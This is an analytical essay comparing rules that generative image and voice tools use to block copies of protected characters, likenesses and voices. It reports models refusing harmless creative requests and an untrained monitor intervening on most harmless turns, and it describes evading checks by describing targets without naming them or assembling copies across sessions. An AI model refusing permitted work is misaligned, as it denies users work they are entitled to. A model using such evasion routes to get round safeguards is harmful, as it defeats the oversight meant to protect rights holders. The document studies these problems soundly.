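The designer asks for a cheerful mascot with ordinary features and gets a video game character from a country she has never visited. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) show that checking prompts for names would do little to help her. They tested 14 image models in March 2026 with prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and logos. When the prompts described a target without naming it, the models refused 7–8% of them on average and produced a recognisable result for 27–28%. The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of prompts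 that named the target, two to five times their refusal rate for descriptions.

The 27–28% figure is rough and probably overstates how often accidents happen. Hoag and colleagues deliberately had a language model describe each target, which an innocent designer wouldn't do. They also used software to recognise the results. In a separate test, that software had an F1 score of 0.71, while answering "yes" to every picture would have scored about 0.63. The test may have been too harsh, because its labels recorded only whether a picture showed the intended target, while the software checked for any protected figure. The refusal rates don't depend on this software, since the researchers took them from the systems' error codes.

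The output rule blocks the mascot whether the resemblance came from the designer or from the model. The trajectory rule also blocks it if the images grew gradually closer to the character, but only because that pattern is wrongly taken as a sign that she was aiming for it. If adding one more ordinary word made the model produce the whole character at once, the record would contain no gradual approach, and the trajectory rule would allow the copy.

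### A voice that really is the user's own

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, considers someone who clones their own voice and is then accused of copying an actor. The study used recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and software that named an actor whenever a clone's similarity to that actor's voice passed a threshold. With a general encoder (the program that turns a voice into an embedding), the software wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside the collection to an actor in it. At the same threshold, it missed 32% of the clones that one voice-conversion system made of actors in the collection.

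Raising the threshold would reduce wrongful matches but miss more real clones. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, with a wrongful match rate of 1.5–10%. Even 1.5% is high for a product whose customers mostly clone their own voices.

The output rule would therefore stop many people from using their own voices. The trajectory rule allows the voice because the resemblance was there from the start and the user's edits don't increase it. The combined rule also allows it in a close case, because the first recording shows where the voice came from.

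### The actor whom the user describes

A user types an actor's name and the system refuses. The user then asks for short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and a little stubble, one at a time. A rule that judges single requests refuses only the one with the name, while a rule that judges the whole sequence counts the name against every later request, even if the resulting face resembles nobody in particular.

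That is too strict, because some users use a name as shorthand for a general type. After the refusal, they may be describing what they wanted in the first place. Descriptions of real people are also often too general to produce a likeness. One of Hoag and colleagues' prompts for Daniel Craig described a tall, lean, rugged actor with blue eyes and a strong jawline, which fits many men. Their software recognised him in only 19 of 56 attempts, although half of the 56 used his name.

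The combined rule considers the name only if the face comes close. The system releases the picture at a similarity score of 0.50 but withholds it at 0.78, because the name makes an accidental resemblance unlikely. Another user with an identical face and no name in the record would get the picture. This difference in treatment is easiest to defend where the right depends on deliberate imitation.

### Editing away from a photograph

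Suppose a user uploads a protected photograph and changes the pose, the light and the angle, so that successive versions score 0.97, 0.90, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.60 for similarity to the original. The output rule withholds the first three versions. The combined rule withholds the first two but delivers the third, because the edits so far have moved away from the photograph. The trajectory rule delivers all five, including two close copies that may infringe on their own.

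Withholding the early versions makes the work difficult because the user can't judge edits they can't see. It also does little to protect the photographer, because the user already has the photograph. A provider that won't deliver close copies could still apply several edits together and show the first version that is no longer a close copy.

### Cases that all four rules get wrong

All four rules stop the parodist, who names the politician and intentionally creates a clear resemblance. Reading the history strengthens the case for refusal, because it confirms that the resemblance is deliberate. The parodist needs an exception based on how they will use the picture, which the provider can't verify. The provider could allow obvious caricatures of public figures and send photorealistic pictures of them to a person for review.

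Current systems still refuse harmless creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, and that Claude Fable 5 classified four harmless prompts as dangerous cyber content. The researchers sometimes had to state that the content was fictional before a model would produce it. A parodist may have to give a similar explanation, but the provider can't tell from it whether the finished picture will mislead anyone.

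The software has nothing to compare the picture with when the subject is a private person. Collecting everyone's face or voice would be a serious intrusion and produce many more wrongful matches. If the user uploads a photograph of the person, the system can use it as a temporary reference for that session. If the user works from memory and says nothing revealing, all four rules will miss the likeness, and the person depicted can only complain after finding it.

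A user can also evade the rules by making parts of a copy in separate sessions. Each part resembles the target too little to cause concern, and each session has its own short history. The output rule and the combined rule can catch the finished copy if the user assembles it in the same product, but the provider never sees a copy assembled elsewhere. Linking sessions would give the trajectory rule more evidence, but it would also combine the records of illustrators who routinely draw figures, clothes and backgrounds separately. Guo and colleagues tested their monitor only within single sessions and list threats that continue across sessions as future work.

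The artist's manner is a difficult case because none of the four rules measures it. The artist's name triggers the request rule, even if the picture would have been generic. The output rule compares the picture with one work at a time, and no single work is close to it. A provider that wants only to follow copyright law is usually right to deliver the picture. If it also wants to protect living artists from cheap substitutes, it has to compare the picture with a whole portfolio, which is harder.

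Rules based on names are also hard to assess from outside. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) analysed prompts that artists gave DALL·E 3. Prompts mentioning Studio Ghibli were more likely to pass, and those mentioning the horror manga artist Junji Ito were more likely to be rejected. This pattern fits a policy that permits studio styles but protects individual artists. It could equally result from a filter against violence, since words such as "knives" and "corpses" were also associated with rejection.

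### Steering the next output away

When an output check finds a resemblance, the system can make another version that is less like the target. For the designer, this is better than a refusal because she never wanted the character. In tests by He and colleagues, the descriptions left out the character's name. Adding the name to the negative prompt cut the number of recognisable characters by more than half, and the pictures still matched the users' general requests.

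An output check can supply that name by identifying the character in a first draft the user never sees. The system should tell the designer what it changed, just as it should when it replaces a name in a prompt.

Steering works less well for the other users. It would spoil the parody and make the person's own voice sound less like them, though it could give the user who described an actor an acceptable face of the same general type.

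### Naming the resemblance

The system could also deliver the mascot with a warning that it looks like a particular character. The designer could then decide what to change, even if she had never heard of the character. But an imitator would learn from the same warning that the attempt had worked, so the provider should give it once and not show a running similarity score.

Warnings about voices would often be wrong. If the provider used the general encoder that Kato tested, about half the people outside the collection who cloned their own voices could be told that they sounded like a professional actor. The warning should therefore describe the match as possible and let the user challenge it.

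### Asking for proof of consent

Proof of consent is most useful for people refining their own voice. For instant clones, the developer of *Alania-2* requires only a user's statement, which is weak proof. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a stricter policy for voices in talking videos, which requires verified consent from the person whose voice is cloned and lets that person ask for the clone to be removed at any time. That right matters because someone may agree to one use and regret it later.

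Consent to use the original voice doesn't cover every voice that edits might produce from it. Suppose the user proves that the first recording is theirs, and after ten edits the voice has a similarity score of 0.93 with that recording and 0.83 with the star's voice. It is still mainly the user's voice. If thirty more edits change the scores to 0.70 and 0.88, the voice is closer to the star's, and the user's consent is no longer a good reason to deliver it. A provider could therefore compare each version with both people's voices.

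The designer can't ask for consent until she learns which character her design resembles. A parodist can rarely get consent from the person they are mocking, so requiring it would let politicians block satire of themselves.

### Declining only one step

In the narrator example, the provider could decline edit 15 and leave the producer with version 14. She could then change the pace or the accent without losing the session. This would disrupt an innocent user's work much less than ending the conversation, and the provider could do it under the output rule without guessing the producer's purpose.

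This approach works only if an acceptable earlier version exists. A user who starts from a protected photograph has no such version, and someone whose natural voice resembles a protected one may have been over the similarity limit from the start.

A monitor also has to use these milder responses at the right time. Guo and colleagues compared their trained monitor with an untrained one that had only instructions for choosing among such responses. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the untrained monitor intervened on 94% of turns in harmless conversations, and the trained one on about 5%. The assistant also wrongly refused about three times as often with the untrained monitor.

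### Human review

Human reviewers can consider context that a similarity score leaves out, such as whether a portrait is obviously satirical. Kato also recommends letting the software abstain and pass uncertain voices to people. But reviewing even a small share of outputs takes many people. If a provider makes 4 billion images a week and sends one in 10,000 to a reviewer who spends two minutes on each, it needs about 330 full-time reviewers. Human review is more realistic for appeals and for the few cases where a mistake would be serious.

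People make mistakes about voices too. Kato describes a study by Hayashi and colleagues of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who appears as an animated character. When viewers compared the VTuber's voice with a different person's, 56% thought both recordings came from the same speaker. The study tested only one performer, with one trial for each condition, so it is weak evidence about reviewers in general. It still suggests a fan of the star might be a poor judge of the user's own voice.

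The order in which reviewers see the evidence also matters. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) showed people pairs of images and told them to judge similarity from the images alone. People still rated the same pair as more similar when they knew one image had been copied from the other, or knew how much creative effort had gone into the protected work. A review in Jotwell notes that they rated similarity on a scale and didn't make the yes-or-no decision a court would require.

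A provider using the combined rule should therefore have the reviewer record a similarity rating before reading the history. Otherwise, seeing the actor's name at turn 1 could make the face at turn 20 seem more like the actor's than it is, and the provider would count the name twice, once in the rating and once in the history.

### How users receive partial help and explanations

People generally dislike refusals, but some much less than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 chatbot responses that answered the question fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a related topic or gave partial help. Compared with full answers, flat refusals lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction more than twice as much as partial help did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between.

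The study supports milder responses, but some of its partial answers would be poor models for an editing tool. Zheng and colleagues defined partial help as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without openly saying that the system was holding something back. A music generator that quietly produced a worse imitation would fit that description. Keeping version 14 and openly declining edit 15 is more honest, but the study didn't test it. The researchers also left out copyright requests and used single exchanges with prepared text answers.

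Refusal policies can't use users' preferences to set how closely a model may imitate a protected voice, likeness or style. In the same study, people preferred full answers even when the researchers had given them a malicious motive to act out. Similarly, a user trying to imitate someone would presumably prefer a perfect copy.

Explanations seem to work best when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people a series of 18 answers each, and most people's series included two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance.

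People found even the explained refusals less satisfying than false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. But the explanations were brief and concerned missing or conflicting information. A designer might react differently to "this now looks like an existing character", because it gives her something to change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people also found short denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that informed or redirected them.

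Creative workers may care about the timing of a refusal as well as its wording. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted when a chatbot refused ordinary requests for help. Their reactions varied with the stage of the work, their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. In a preliminary study with eight other writers, one thought a question about the user's motives would make a refusal "gentler".

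In Qin and colleagues' design, however, the chatbot asked the question and then refused regardless of the answer. An editing tool that did this would waste the time of the person with the naturally similar voice, since their answer is the best reason to deliver the recording.
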